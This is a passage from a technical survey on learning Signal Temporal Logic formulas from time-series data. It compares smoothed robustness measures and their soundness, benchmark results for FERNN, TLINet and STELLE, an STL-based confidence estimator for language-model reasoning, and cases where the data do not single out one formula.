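*SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) reports these errors in simulations of a wheeled robot and of a robot arm working beside a person. In both, the log-sum-exp robustness was positive on a trajectory that violated the specification. An optimiser required to keep the wheeled robot's log-sum-exp robustness above a margin also returned a path that violated the specification.

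### Sparse softmax

Li and colleagues' sparse softmax rescales the values before weighting them:

1. Set the values outside the time window to zero.
2. Divide every value by the absolute value of the largest one (or by 1 if the largest is zero), and multiply by a constant h.
3. Give each value the weight e^(βx), where x is its rescaled value.
4. Take the average of the original values inside the window, using these weights.

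The largest value in the example is 0.1. With h = 1, the values in the window become 1, −1, −10 and −20, so steps 3 and 4 get almost no weight. The average is 0.88 × 0.1 − 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.076, which has the right sign.

For n values, the sign is always right if

h·e^(βh) > (n − 1) / (eβ)

To prove this, suppose the largest value is positive. After rescaling it equals h, and it contributes h·e^(βh) to the weighted sum. Every other value x contributes x·e^(βx), which is at least −1/(eβ). The other n − 1 values therefore subtract at most (n − 1)/(eβ) in total, which the condition ensures is too little to make the sum negative. If no value is positive, their weighted average cannot be positive either.

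The condition is easy to meet. It depends on β and h only through their product βh, and the product required grows slowly with the length of the recording. A product of 1 is enough for 8 values, about 2.3 for 61 and about 4.4 for 1,000.

For G, the network flips the signs, applies the same function and flips the result back. (This leaves a small gap. If the smallest value in a G window is exactly zero and the others are positive, sparse softmax returns a positive number, but Li and colleagues count zero as a violation.)

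Sparse softmax has two side effects. One is a sudden jump in the output at the boundary between the verdicts. If no value in the window is positive, the zeros from outside the window are the largest values. Step 2 then divides by 1, and the function becomes an ordinary softmax. In the example, as the threshold in F[1,4](x > c) rises towards 1.1, the output falls smoothly to almost 0, then drops to −0.35 at 1.1. The sign is correct on both sides of the jump, but the gradient does not reflect the drop.

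Improving a value can also lower the result. Raising step 2 from −0.1 to −0.05 lowers the output from 0.076 to 0.073, because step 2 gains weight while still below the average. The gradient for such steps has the wrong sign. Kogkalidis describes the same fault in ordinary softmax.

### Averaged max

For "and" and "or", TLINet uses a different function, the averaged max. This is the expected maximum when each part i is included at random with its selection probability pᵢ.

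Computed directly, this average has a term for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections, which is over a million for 20 parts. Sorting the parts from largest to smallest avoids this. The largest value is the maximum whenever it is selected, the second largest is the maximum when it is selected and the largest is not, and so on. For sorted values x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, the average is

x₁p₁ + x₂p₂(1 − p₁) + x₃p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

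This has one term per part, so 20 parts need 20 terms. For "and", the same sum runs from the smallest value upwards.

The result is sound only when every selection probability is 0 or 1. Suppose that in "A or B", A has robustness 0.5 and selection probability 0.6, while B has robustness −3 and selection probability 0.9. The averaged max is 0.5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.78, so the network rejects the trajectory. Decoding keeps both parts because both probabilities are at least 0.5, and the decoded formula accepts the trajectory because its exact robustness is 0.5.

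Averaging can change the verdict even when the selection probabilities are close to 1. With two parts at 0.01 and −5, each selected with probability 0.99, the averaged max is −0.04, while the true max is 0.01.

### What the guarantees assume about the weights

Both guarantees are about weights that are exactly 0 or 1, but during training many weights are not.

The published proof covers only weights of 0 and 1, but steps on the sloping edges of TLINet's time windows have weights in between. The argument still works for these steps if any step with a positive weight counts as inside the window, but that window may be wider than the one in the formula. Suppose training has moved the start of the window in the example to 1.3, with edges one step wide. Step 1 then has weight 0.7, and the network outputs 0.078. Taken literally, F[1.3,4] covers only steps 2 to 4, where the robustness is −0.1. Rounding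 1.3 to 1 when decoding would make the signs agree, but the same rounding would turn 1.6 into 2 and exclude step 1.

The probabilities for selecting parts of the formula are usually fractional for much of training, and the binarising penalty does not force them to reach 0 or 1.

TLINet rounds the switch between "and" and "or" before computing the output, so the guarantee holds throughout training. Li and colleagues also offer a version that blends the two operators according to their probabilities instead of rounding. The blend gives smoother gradients but loses the guarantee until the probability reaches 0 or 1. For example, with values of 1 and −3 and a 0.6 probability of "or", the blend is −0.6, although "or" alone gives 1.

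The decoded formula is ordinary STL with exact robustness, so smoothing doesn't affect how it is evaluated, but the formula may classify trajectories differently from the network. A simple safeguard is to recompute the misclassification rate (MCR) with the decoded formula and exact minimums and maximums, which takes a single pass through the data.

### Replacing the minimum with a mean

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, wanted a score that rewards a signal for satisfying a condition at many steps, not just at the critical one. Exact robustness gives an "and" of 1, 1, 1 the same score as an "and" of 1, 10, 10.

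Their method first checks which verdict applies and then uses a formula that can only give that sign. For "and" and G over m values:

- If all the values are positive, the robustness is the geometric mean of (1 + value), minus 1.
- Otherwise, it is the sum of the negative values divided by m, with the positive ones counted as zero.

For "or" and F the two cases swap roles. The measure is sound by construction, but it jumps at the boundary. With two values, 0.5 and one just above zero, "and" gives about 0.22, and it gives 0 once the second value reaches zero. Li and colleagues cite this discontinuity as a reason not to use the measure in a neural network, although their sparse softmax can jump too.

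Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, examined which properties a smoothed "and" can have. The properties they list also apply to G, which is an "and" over time.

| Property | Exact minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: the sign gives the verdict | yes | yes |
| Equal values give that same value, and order does not matter | yes | yes |
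| Weak smoothness: no jumps, and a continuous gradient wherever one value is the smallest | no | no |
| Shadow-lifting: raising one of several equal values raises the result | no | yes |
| The result lies between the smallest and the largest value | yes | yes |
| Scale-invariance: multiplying all values by a number multiplies the result by it | yes | no |

The table gives their verdicts, but the "no" for weak smoothness of the exact minimum looks like a mistake, because the gradient of a minimum changes only where two values tie for smallest, and their definition excludes those points.

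They also prove that no "and" can be sound, return equal values unchanged and be smooth everywhere. If one value is zero and the other is positive, soundness forces the result to be zero, because the result must change sign when the first value does. So when both values start at zero, raising either one alone leaves the result at zero, and the gradient there is zero. If the function were smooth, raising both values together by a tiny amount would then change the result by much less than that amount. But if equal values are returned unchanged, the result must rise by exactly that amount.

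Sparse softmax is sound and returns equal values unchanged, so it cannot be smooth, but its jump is avoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas construct an "and" with all six properties that is continuous and has kinks only at ties. It uses weighted averages whose weights depend on each value's distance from the smallest one, relative to the size of the smallest. However, raising one value can lower the result, and they show that this is true of any "and" with all six properties.

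The methods compare as follows on the example signal:

| Method | F[1,4](x > 1), satisfied | F[2,4](x > 1), violated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | −0.246 | −0.518 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | 0.922 | 0.342 |
| Sparse softmax, β = h = 1 | 0.076 | −0.518 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, with x halved to fit its range | 0.006 | −0.243 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, with the setting from their tests | 0.100 | −0.100 |

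Having more of the properties does not guarantee better learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three measures on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions. The learning method could also use a guiding controller that steered it towards the goal. They ran each combination 25 times and counted how often the robot found a feasible solution:

| Guidance | Exact | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Their measure |
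|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% | 60% |
| Weak | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Strong | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The task was to learn a robot's movements for a fixed formula, using a method that samples possible movements instead of computing gradients. Without guidance, the exact minimum did best. When the paper's own measure succeeded, it reached a satisfying solution in 20 to 25 per cent less time than the exact minimum. These results may not carry over to learning the formula itself, but they show that sparse feedback is not always the main obstacle.

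### A bound in one direction

For Damera and colleagues, "sound" means only that a positive result guarantees satisfaction. Their smoothed maximum chooses weights pᵢ that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ pᵢrᵢ − (γ/2) Σ pᵢ²

Without the second term, all the weight would go to the largest value. The second term favours spreading the weight, but values far below the largest still get exactly zero. A constant shift then keeps the result at or below the true maximum. The error at each operator is at most γ/2, however many steps the window has.

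In the example, γ = 1 gives weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 and a robustness of −0.115, so a satisfying signal counts as a violation. With γ = 0.2 the robustness is 0.025, which has the right sign, but all the weight is on step 1 and the gradient is as sparse as the gradient of the exact robustness.

In control, it is acceptable for smoothed robustness to reject a trajectory that satisfies the formula, but never to accept one that violates it. Both are errors in classification, so a classifier needs the two-sided guarantee that Li and colleagues aim for.

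This method has an advantage on long recordings. Subtracting the largest possible error also makes log-sum-exp safe in this one-sided sense, but its gradient spreads over all the nearly critical steps. In the robot arm task, the share of log-sum-exp's gradient on the violating steps fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, while the share for the new method stayed at 1.

### What a margin adds

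The margin in TLINet's hinge loss can make up for unsound smoothing. If the smoothing error never exceeds the margin, every trajectory that meets the margin gets the same verdict from the formula and the network. Mehdipour and colleagues mention such a threshold as the condition for trusting earlier smooth measures.

The wave formula G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08) takes a minimum over 32 steps and a maximum over 13. With β = 10, its log-sum-exp robustness can be too low by at most ln(32)/10 = 0.35 and too high by at most ln(13)/10 = 0.26. A margin of 0.35 is therefore enough to preserve the verdict, but new trajectories may not meet it.

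When smoothing is sound, the margin serves only to choose between thresholds, because the smoothed robustness already has the correct sign. But the network computes the margin from smoothed robustness, which may differ from the formula's exact robustness. For G[0,2](x > 0.5) on the example signal, sparse softmax with β = h = 1 gives 0.65, while the exact robustness is 0.4. Anyone reporting a margin for a learned formula should compute it from the exact robustness.

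### Units

Robustness depends on the units of the measurements. Suppose a car must satisfy (speed < 34) and (gap > 10), with speed in metres per second and the gap in metres. At 32 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, the margins are 2 and 5. The robustness is the smaller margin, 2, and the gradient goes to the speed. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 7.2, so the robustness becomes 5 and the gradient goes to the gap, although the verdict is unchanged. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that values that mix units in this way have no direct physical meaning. In the search for inputs that break a requirement, one signal can hide another, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls the scale problem.

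Smoothing can also make the verdict depend on the units. If the example signal were in units a tenth of the size, the robustness values would be 1, −1, −10 and −20, and softmax with β = 1 would give 0.76 instead of −0.246. Switching from centimetres to millimetres would therefore correct the verdict. Sparse softmax does this rescaling itself when the largest value is positive. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses smooth thresholds that change from 0 to 1 over about 10 cm, which suited its tasks because the lengths were in centimetres.

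The usual remedy is to scale each measurement by its normal range. The 2026 paper on first-order logic suggests using known operating limits, and Mehdipour and colleagues require all signals to lie between −1 and 1. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) rescales the robustness itself to between 0 and 1, but a value of 0 then no longer strictly means a violation.

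Scaling makes the units irrelevant, but the choice of range still affects which signal is critical. If the speed ranges over 60 m/s and the gap over 100 m, the car's margins become 0.033 and 0.05, and speed is critical. If the gap ranges over 200 m, its margin is 0.025 and the gap is critical. When a formula is learned, the ranges therefore influence the thresholds that training produces.

### Software for differentiating robustness

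stlcg processes a recording one step at a time, so it gives wrong values with softmax. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, an average of averages is not the average of the whole. Values that enter early are smoothed more times. For the example, softmax gives −0.246 when it processes all four values together, but when applied one value at a time it gives −0.08 from the last step backwards and −0.52 from the first step forwards. Exact maximums and log-sum-exp do not have this problem.

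The STLCG++ library processes the whole window at once, so softmax gives its proper value. The user chooses the smoothing method, and whether the smoothed robustness is sound depends on that choice. The user also chooses what values to assume after the recording ends. For F[1,3](s > 0) at the last step of the signal 0, 1, …, 7, repeating the final value gives a robustness of 7, while filling in a large negative number gives −100,000.

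To avoid errors in the code, *GradSTL*'s developers defined smoothed robustness and its gradient in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, proved the gradient correct and generated the code automatically from the definitions. They also proved soundness, but only in the limit as the smoothing approaches zero. At any practical setting, *GradSTL* uses log-sum-exp, so smoothing can still flip the sign of the robustness and change the formula's verdict.

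*GradSTL*'s published definition of G also mixes units, because it compares robustness with the time since the window opened. Even without smoothing, a violation by 5 one second into the window counts as a violation by only 1. A violation at the first step comes out as 0, which *GradSTL* treats as undecided.

Kogkalidis's library, telos, lets users evaluate the same formula with any of sixteen ways of computing "and" and "or", and automatically searches for cases where each breaks the laws of logic. It covers linear temporal logic, which has no time bounds. Kogkalidis found that the standard options had either sound verdicts with almost no gradient or useful gradients with unsound verdicts. The proposed compromise, mellowmax, is log-sum-exp with the sum replaced by an average:

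(1/β) ln((1/m) Σ e^(βrᵢ))

Log-mean-exp has the same gradient as log-sum-exp, but it gives a steady condition the same score however long it lasts. Unlike softmax, it never falls when a value rises. However, it is not sound. For F[1,4](x > 1) with β = 1 it gives −0.46, which is further from the exact value of 0.1 than softmax's result.

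## Accuracy and running time in head-to-head tests

Few experiments compare different kinds of formula learner on the same recordings. The broadest is by Fronda and Abbas, who compared their network FERNN with two search methods, enumeration by length and the ordered-graph search they call the lattice method.

### FERNN against the search methods

Fronda and Abbas used four datasets. The first contains 100 ten-second recordings of a phone's acceleration, half from people moving and half from people at rest. The second comes from 2,000 runs of a simulated train, half with the brakes disabled. The third has 131 heart recordings with a normal rhythm and 133 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. For the fourth, they took vehicle paths from the ride-hailing company Lyft and shifted copies of them by random amounts of up to 20 in x and in y. The task was to tell the originals from the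 shifted copies.

They tested the FERNN for each formula length on a fifth of the recordings, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the MCR with full training and the time for a single network. (The paper prints no unit for the times, but seconds seem most likely.)

| Data | FERNN, length 2 | FERNN, lengths 3–6 | Best by enumeration | FERNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 155–470 |
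| Train speed | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 843–2,880 |
| Heart recordings | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 177–973 |
| Vehicle paths | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1,064–5,985 |

On the phone and train data, one threshold nearly separates the classes, so FERNN and enumeration do equally well. The heart recordings are harder. Enumeration found a limit on how fast the heart rate rises, while FERNN's best formula limits how fast it falls. The test set has only about 53 recordings, so the difference between error rates of 0.07 and 0.10 is one or two recordings. The lattice method did much worse than both.

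FERNN's longer heart formulas were useless, including the one of length 6, which rejects every recording. The network allowed any length up to 6 could have returned the good short formula, but it instead returned "the change in heart rate is at most 71 at some point", which scored 0.47 and is presumably true of nearly everyone.

No method did well on the vehicle paths. The lattice method scored 0.50, no better than accepting everything, and Fronda and Abbas suspect that the measurements don't contain enough information to separate the classes. Their own results suggest otherwise. FERNN's best formula was F(y ≥ −1.4) and enumeration's was F(y < 1.5). A path violates the first only if y is always below −1.4, and the second only if y is always at least 1.5, so no path violates both. Each formula lowers the MCR by about 0.20 from the 0.50 of accepting everything. Because they reject different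 paths, the two reductions add up, and the formula

F(y ≥ −1.4) and F(y < 1.5)

should have an MCR of about 0.10. This formula has length 5. FERNN's length-5 network reached 0.07 on these data without rounding its weights, but 0.50 with rounding. Enumeration would have had to get through 2,880 shorter structures first, since there are four measurements and two directions of inequality, and it timed out on everything longer than 2.

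The running times are hard to interpret because the two search methods stopped as soon as they found a formula with an MCR below 0.2, whereas FERNN could train for up to 5,000 passes through the data. Stopping early accounts for some of the searches' speed, and they might have found better formulas if they had continued. FERNN also ran in Python, while the search programs were the original MATLAB versions.

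FERNN was usually the slower method. When Fronda and Abbas also tried stopping it once the loss had not improved for 50 passes, it was faster than the search methods on the heart and vehicle data. But on the vehicle data it was faster only because it stopped early, and all five runs ended with an MCR of 0.50. Fronda and Abbas say that the search methods can be preferable for small datasets with few measurements. Because many of the formulas in their results are short, they also conclude that the field needs a richer selection of datasets.

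### TLINet on ships and waves

Li and colleagues compared three sizes of TLINet with four other methods on the 2,000 ship tracks, which have 60 steps each.

| Method | MCR | Errors per 2,000 ships | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLINet, small | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| TLINet, medium | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| TLINet, large | 0 | 0 | 129 |
| Long short-term memory network | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Boosted trees | 0.0100 | 20 | 1,996 |
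| Decision tree | 0.0195 | 39 | 140 |
| Lattice graph | 0.0885 | 177 | 996 |

The running times may come from different computers. Li and colleagues trained TLINet on a 64-core processor with an NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card. They took the formulas for the decision tree and the lattice graph from earlier papers, which had used more finely sampled tracks, and rescaled the time bounds to match. If their running times also come from those papers, they reflect older hardware and longer recordings. This could easily explain the small gap between TLINet and the single tree, but it is less likely to explain all of the gap with the boosted trees, which took 74 times as long as the smallest TLINet.

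The error rates of the baselines also depend on who ran them. Bombara reported 0.8 per cent for trees with three levels of questions chosen by information gain. That is less than half the decision tree's rate in this table and slightly below that of the boosted trees. Li and colleagues do not say whether they measured their own error rates for the ships on tracks outside the training set.

The ship tracks are the closest thing this field has to a shared benchmark, but they are so easy to classify that they can't be used to rank the best methods. A short formula with one threshold on x and one on y separates the classes, and four of the seven entries in the table make no errors. Results from different papers are also hard to combine because Liang and colleagues average over ten runs and use 61 time steps, Bombara uses finer sampling, and some later work divides the ships into three classes.

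Li and colleagues also tested TLINet on the fast and slow waves, with 1,000 of each kind, random phases and amplitudes from 1 to 5. The five training runs, each with a different fifth of the data held out, took 229 seconds on average and made no errors on clean waves. After adding random noise to the waves, they applied the same formulas again:

| Formula | MCR with noise |
|---|---|
| G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08) | 0.010 |
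| G[10,45] F[5,16](y < 0.03) | 0.030 |
| G[0,33] F[6,18](y < −0.06) | 0.000 |
| G[2,35] F[1,13](y > 0.07) | 0.000 |
| G[0,30] F[4,16](y > 0.05) | 0.005 |

The mean is 0.009. The worst of the five is the formula whose last inner window runs past the end of the recording. Only 10 steps of that window fall within the recording, about as long as a fast wave stays above zero, so a little noise may hide the dip that the formula requires.

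The test shows that a nested formula can still work under some noise, but Li and colleagues only plot the noise, without stating its size. They also did not run any other method on the waves. Bombara's second-level templates include G directly around F, so a decision tree with one question could express the same formulas. Nobody has reported how long it would take to find such a tree.

All of these tests draw the training and test recordings from the same source. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* covers the case where a formula is later applied to different recordings, for example because operating conditions have changed. It refines a formula from TLINet on a small set of recordings from the new setting, giving more weight to recordings that are common there but rare in the training data. To compute the weight, the method divides the distance to a recording's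 k-th nearest neighbour in the training data by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the new data, and raises the ratio to the number of dimensions. With distances of 4 and 2 in two dimensions, the weight is 4 before rescaling. The weighting and a recalibrated decision threshold together made predictions in the new setting more reliable.

### Accurate classes, violated formulas

With more than two classes, a method can classify well even when its formulas are wrong about many trajectories. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on TLINet's design in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* and learned one formula per class. Ideally, a trajectory satisfies the formula of its own class and violates all the others. When no class fits this pattern perfectly, the program adds up, for each class, how far the robustness values are on the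 wrong side of zero and picks the class with the smallest total.

Suppose a ship has robustness −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8 for the formulas of three classes, so it violates all three. For each class, only the robustness for its own formula has the wrong sign, so the totals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The program chooses the first class because its total is smallest. That choice may be correct even though the ship violates the class's formula.

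Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on trajectories held out from training. They used the ship trajectories in three classes, 17,500 artificial trajectories in seven classes, and 3,620 robot arm movements from CALVIN, a benchmark with twelve tabletop tasks.

| Data | Correct class | Satisfies its own class's formula | All formulas have the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 98.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |
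| Artificial | 99.6% | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| Robot arm | 90.1% | 71.7% | 57.9% |

The clearest case is the robot task of rotating an object. Its formula contains a height limit slightly outside the range of the recorded movements, so using the formula alone to detect rotation would reject every test movement. The program still classifies 71 per cent of them correctly. The accuracy of the whole classifier is therefore the wrong score for a formula that has to work by itself.

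The same experiments provide a practical check on smoothed robustness. On all 21,562 pairs of a test trajectory and a formula, the network's sign agreed with the sign of exact robustness. The sizes did not always agree, and the choice of class depends on them. On the artificial data, accuracy was 99.5 per cent with the network's values and 96.4 per cent with exact ones. On the ships it went the other way, from 96.0 to 98.0 per cent. (These models have slightly different thresholds from the ones in the table, because Wang and colleagues had tightened them after training.)

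### STELLE against black-box classifiers

The comparisons so far involve few methods from outside the field. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, compared an STL-based classifier called STELLE with many standard classifiers for time series. STELLE does not search for one formula. It computes how a trajectory relates to a fixed bank of formulas and lets a neural network decide from the results:

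1. Generate random formulas of limited size and compute their robustness on a fixed set of signals. Keep a formula only if its pattern of values differs enough from those already in the bank. The bank can serve many datasets, with the time bounds stretched to fit the length of the recordings.
2. Give each formula a relevance score for the new trajectory. The score comes from a kernel, a measure of similarity that compares trajectories and formulas by how they behave on randomly generated signals.
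3. Compute how unusual the trajectory's robustness would be in the other classes. If a formula has a mean robustness of 2 there, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trajectory has −1, the difference is 6 standard deviations.
4. Multiply the two scores and pass the products for all formulas and classes to a small neural network, which outputs the class.

To explain a decision, STELLE traces the network's output back to the formulas that contributed most. It adjusts their thresholds, negates those that are false of the trajectory, and joins them with "and". One explanation for a finger-gesture recording was F[30,40](x1 ≥ 2.156). To describe a whole class, STELLE picks a small set of these explanations and joins them with "or".

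Ferfoglia and colleagues tested STELLE on ten datasets from a public archive of multivariate time series, where its average accuracy was 0.64. Ten of the other classifiers averaged between 0.63 and 0.79, and only one of them scored below STELLE. Ferfoglia and colleagues call STELLE's accuracy competitive, which is fair for some datasets but overstates the results on others. On epilepsy recordings it reached 0.94, against an average of 0.97 for the others. On brain recordings with four classes it reached 0.27, about what random guessing would give, while the best method reached 0.52. On spectra for measuring ethanol, also with four classes, it reached 0.32 and the best method 0.82.

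The scores for the other classifiers come from a 2021 benchmark study, and Ferfoglia and colleagues followed the same protocol of 30 runs per dataset. They tuned some of STELLE's settings separately for each dataset. They did not include any other STL learner in the comparison, so the results do not show whether TLINet or a decision tree would have done better on the same data.

The explanations were measured on the three datasets where the analysis finished fastest. Length is the number of symbols in the simplified formula, counted so that TLINet's ship formula has length 5.

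| Data | Accuracy of STELLE | Mean length, one trajectory | Mean length, whole class | Class members that satisfy the class formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic motions | 0.96 | 9.1 | 30.2 | 50.0% |
| Finger gestures | 0.84 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 66.7% |
| Epilepsy | 0.94 | 9.2 | 101.8 | 74.6% |

The explanation lengths for single trajectories cover only those that STELLE classified correctly. When it misclassified a trajectory, its explanation for the class it chose was longer, at 19 symbols instead of 9 for the basic motions.

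All the explanations for single trajectories scored perfectly on class separation. The score counts only training trajectories from other classes that get the opposite result, and STELLE tunes the thresholds to separate the classes. A formula true of one trajectory and nothing else would also score perfectly. The test for class formulas is harder because they have to cover every member of the class. They reject 94 to 99 per cent of outsiders but miss between a quarter and a half of the members.

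STELLE classifies trajectories with a network and produces formulas afterwards, whereas the other approaches classify with the formula itself. STELLE's formulas can therefore disagree with its classifications. For the basic motions, the network classified 96 per cent of trajectories correctly, but only half of the trajectories satisfied the formula for their class.

### Confidence traces of language models

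Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, applied STL to a new kind of signal, the confidence of a language model as it writes out its reasoning. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word it produces. Mao and colleagues split each answer into steps and averaged the probabilities in each step to get a short trajectory of confidence values. They then used a structure search adapted from TeLEx to look for formulas that separate the trajectories of correct answers from those of wrong ones. A typical building block requires confidence to stay above some level between two steps.

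The search returns some formulas typical of correct answers and others typical of errors. A second neural network sets their thresholds and time bounds for each question. The program converts each formula's robustness into a probability and combines these into one estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Here too, the formulas serve as inputs to a larger model and do not classify on their own.

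The tests covered twelve combinations of three models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B) and four sets of reasoning questions. The main score was calibration error, the average gap between the confidence an estimator gives to a group of answers and the share of those answers that are correct. The STL method had a lower error than all five existing methods in eight of the twelve combinations. For Qwen3 on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, its error was 0.035, compared with 0.200 for the best existing method.

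An estimator can have low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, an estimator that always gives 60 per cent has no calibration error but can't identify mistakes. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, penalises this, and always giving 50 per cent scores 0.25. The STL method had the best Brier score in five of the twelve combinations, or seven if four entries for InternalInspector are excluded because their Brier scores and calibration errors contradict each other. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the calibration error, but one of these entries has a Brier score of 0.001 and a calibration error of 0.995. For Gemma on SciQ, a set of science questions, the STL method scored 0.245, barely better than always giving 50 per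 cent, while a method that compares several sampled answers scored 0.049.

Mao and colleagues also report that, with ten formulas, a correct answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one 62 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Each estimate takes about 0.55 seconds per answer, much less time than methods that sample several answers need.

Failure patterns transferred between tasks better than success patterns. With formulas learned on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks, Qwen3's calibration error on CLadder was 0.258 using both kinds of pattern and 0.084 using only failure patterns. Failure patterns alone did better in eight of nine such transfers. Formulas learned on CLadder itself gave an error of 0.057, even with the same thresholds for every question.

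## Whether the data single out one formula

Two formulas can have the same error rate and still mean different things. Fronda and Abbas call this problem under-determinism and think it threatens the main reason for learning formulas, which is to explain why some behaviour counts as good. If many formulas classify the data equally well, they are equally good explanations, and it becomes hard to treat any one of them as the explanation.

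Some ties between formulas are harmless because the formulas mean the same thing. Others are a problem for anyone who wants to use a formula as a monitor or a requirement, because the formulas agree on every recording collected so far but would give different verdicts on a new one.

### Formulas that tie

In the simplest case, the train data, FERNN learned that the speed never goes above 39.8, and enumeration learned that it is always below 34.3. Both had an MCR of 0.03. The two formulas differ only on trains whose top speed lies between the two limits, so the data must contain few such trains, or about as many normal as faulty. The data therefore aren't enough to tell whether a train that reaches 37 has a fault.

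On the phone recordings, FERNN found a different error-free formula at every length from 2 to 6. The one of length 2 was G(x > −0.81), where x measures how much the acceleration varies, and enumeration found G(x > −0.65). A person whose recording dips to −0.7 is moving according to FERNN's formula and at rest according to the other. The network that could choose any length up to 6 returned a third error-free answer:

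((x < −0.4) U (x > 1.6)) or G(x ≥ −0.8)

This formula also accepts someone who rests at −0.9 and then suddenly jumps to 1.7, which both short formulas reject.

The heart recordings are a worse case because the tied formulas concern different things. One limits how fast the heart rate falls and the other how fast it rises. Even when Fronda and Abbas gave FERNN graded labels based on the rise limit itself, G(change < 5.8), it learned a formula about falls:

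not ((F(heart rate ≥ 19.7)) U (change ≤ −4.8))

The condition on a heart rate of 19.7 presumably holds for everyone, so the formula means that the heart rate never drops by 4.8 or more in one step. Its MCR was 0.10, against 0.07 for the formula that produced the labels. In the same experiment on the train data, FERNN recovered a limit of 34.2 from labels based on a limit of 34.3.

The three sizes of TLINet that Li and colleagues trained on the ship tracks all reached an MCR of zero, with these formulas:

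| Network | Formula |
|---|---|
| Small | F[55,60](x < 25.89) and G[0,16](y > 23.77) |
| Medium | F[58,60](x < 31.00) and G[10,16](y > 24.60) |
| Large | F[49,55](x < 37.05) and G[11,14](y > 23.71) |

The formulas have the same structure and overlap considerably. Any ship that satisfies one of them has y above 23.71 from step 11 to step 14 and x below 37.05 at some point from step 49 onwards. But it is easy to invent ships that satisfy one formula and violate another. In the table below, y stays above 25 for the first 17 steps except where noted.

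| Invented ship | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at x = 36 from step 49 on | abnormal | abnormal | normal |
| Is at x = 35 at step 55 and at 28 from step 58 on | abnormal | normal | normal |
| Is at x = 24 at step 55 and back at 34 from step 58 on | normal | abnormal | normal |
| Stays at x = 38 until step 55, then is at 25 from step 58 on | normal | normal | abnormal |
| Has y = 23 until step 5, and is at x = 20 from step 49 on | abnormal | normal | normal |

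All three formulas classified the ship tracks without error, so the tracks include no ship on which they disagree. More tracks of the same kind probably wouldn't help in choosing among the formulas.

The wave formulas also share a structure, a G around an F, but three of the five require y to keep dropping below a threshold near zero, and two require it to keep rising above one. Li and colleagues work out that any successful formula of this kind needs a threshold near zero, an inner window between 10 and 20 steps long, and windows that together span more than 20 steps. Every formula that meets these conditions works, and the data give no reason to prefer one. A fast wave shifted upwards by 6 would distinguish between them. It never comes near zero, so it satisfies G[2,35] F[1,13](y > 0.07) and violates G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08).

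Sometimes we know that two tied formulas cannot both be right. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* reports two formulas for a simulated robot arm putting a block in a basket. Both require the block to be inside a box from step 17 to step 19, and their error rates on the target data are 0.0125 and 0.015. One box has its lower edge at y = 59.64 and the other at 45.47, and the second is about 60 per cent larger. The basket has only one lower edge, so at least one box has its lower edge in the wrong place.

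The ship and wave examples suggest that the data can determine a formula's general shape but only narrow its numbers to a range. Instead of a single formula, an analyst could report this range or the conditions that all the tied formulas share. This would not work for the heart data, because a limit on rises and a limit on falls have nothing in common.

### Ways of breaking a tie

The most common way to break a tie is to prefer the shorter formula, which TLINet does with a sparsity penalty and enumeration does by trying short formulas first. This preference rules out the long phone formula containing "until", but it does not help with the train or heart data, where the competing formulas are equally long.

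A short formula can also leave out part of the requirement. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* includes a task in which the robot must put block A into the basket and then block B. The learned formula is

G[24,38]((112.10 < x₁ < 146.98) and (63.74 < y₁ < 88.83))

where x₁ and y₁ are the coordinates of block A. Block B does not appear in it. The formula misclassified only about 2 per cent of the test trajectories, so the position of block A was nearly always enough to tell success from failure. However, a robot that puts block A in the basket and drops block B on the floor satisfies the formula. The paper describes the formula as simplified but sufficient, which is true of classifying these trajectories but not of describing the task.

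Another option is to prefer the widest margin. This gives a single best threshold, such as 33.5 in the speed example, but that number is only the midpoint between the fastest normal run and the slowest speeding one. Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding a wide margin can make formulas worse. When they removed the reward, the share of ships that satisfied the formula for their own class rose from 92.4 to 98.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 98 to 100 per cent. On their artificial data, removing it raised the share of trajectories that satisfied the formula for their own class, but lowered the share that every formula classified correctly from 72 to 57 per cent.

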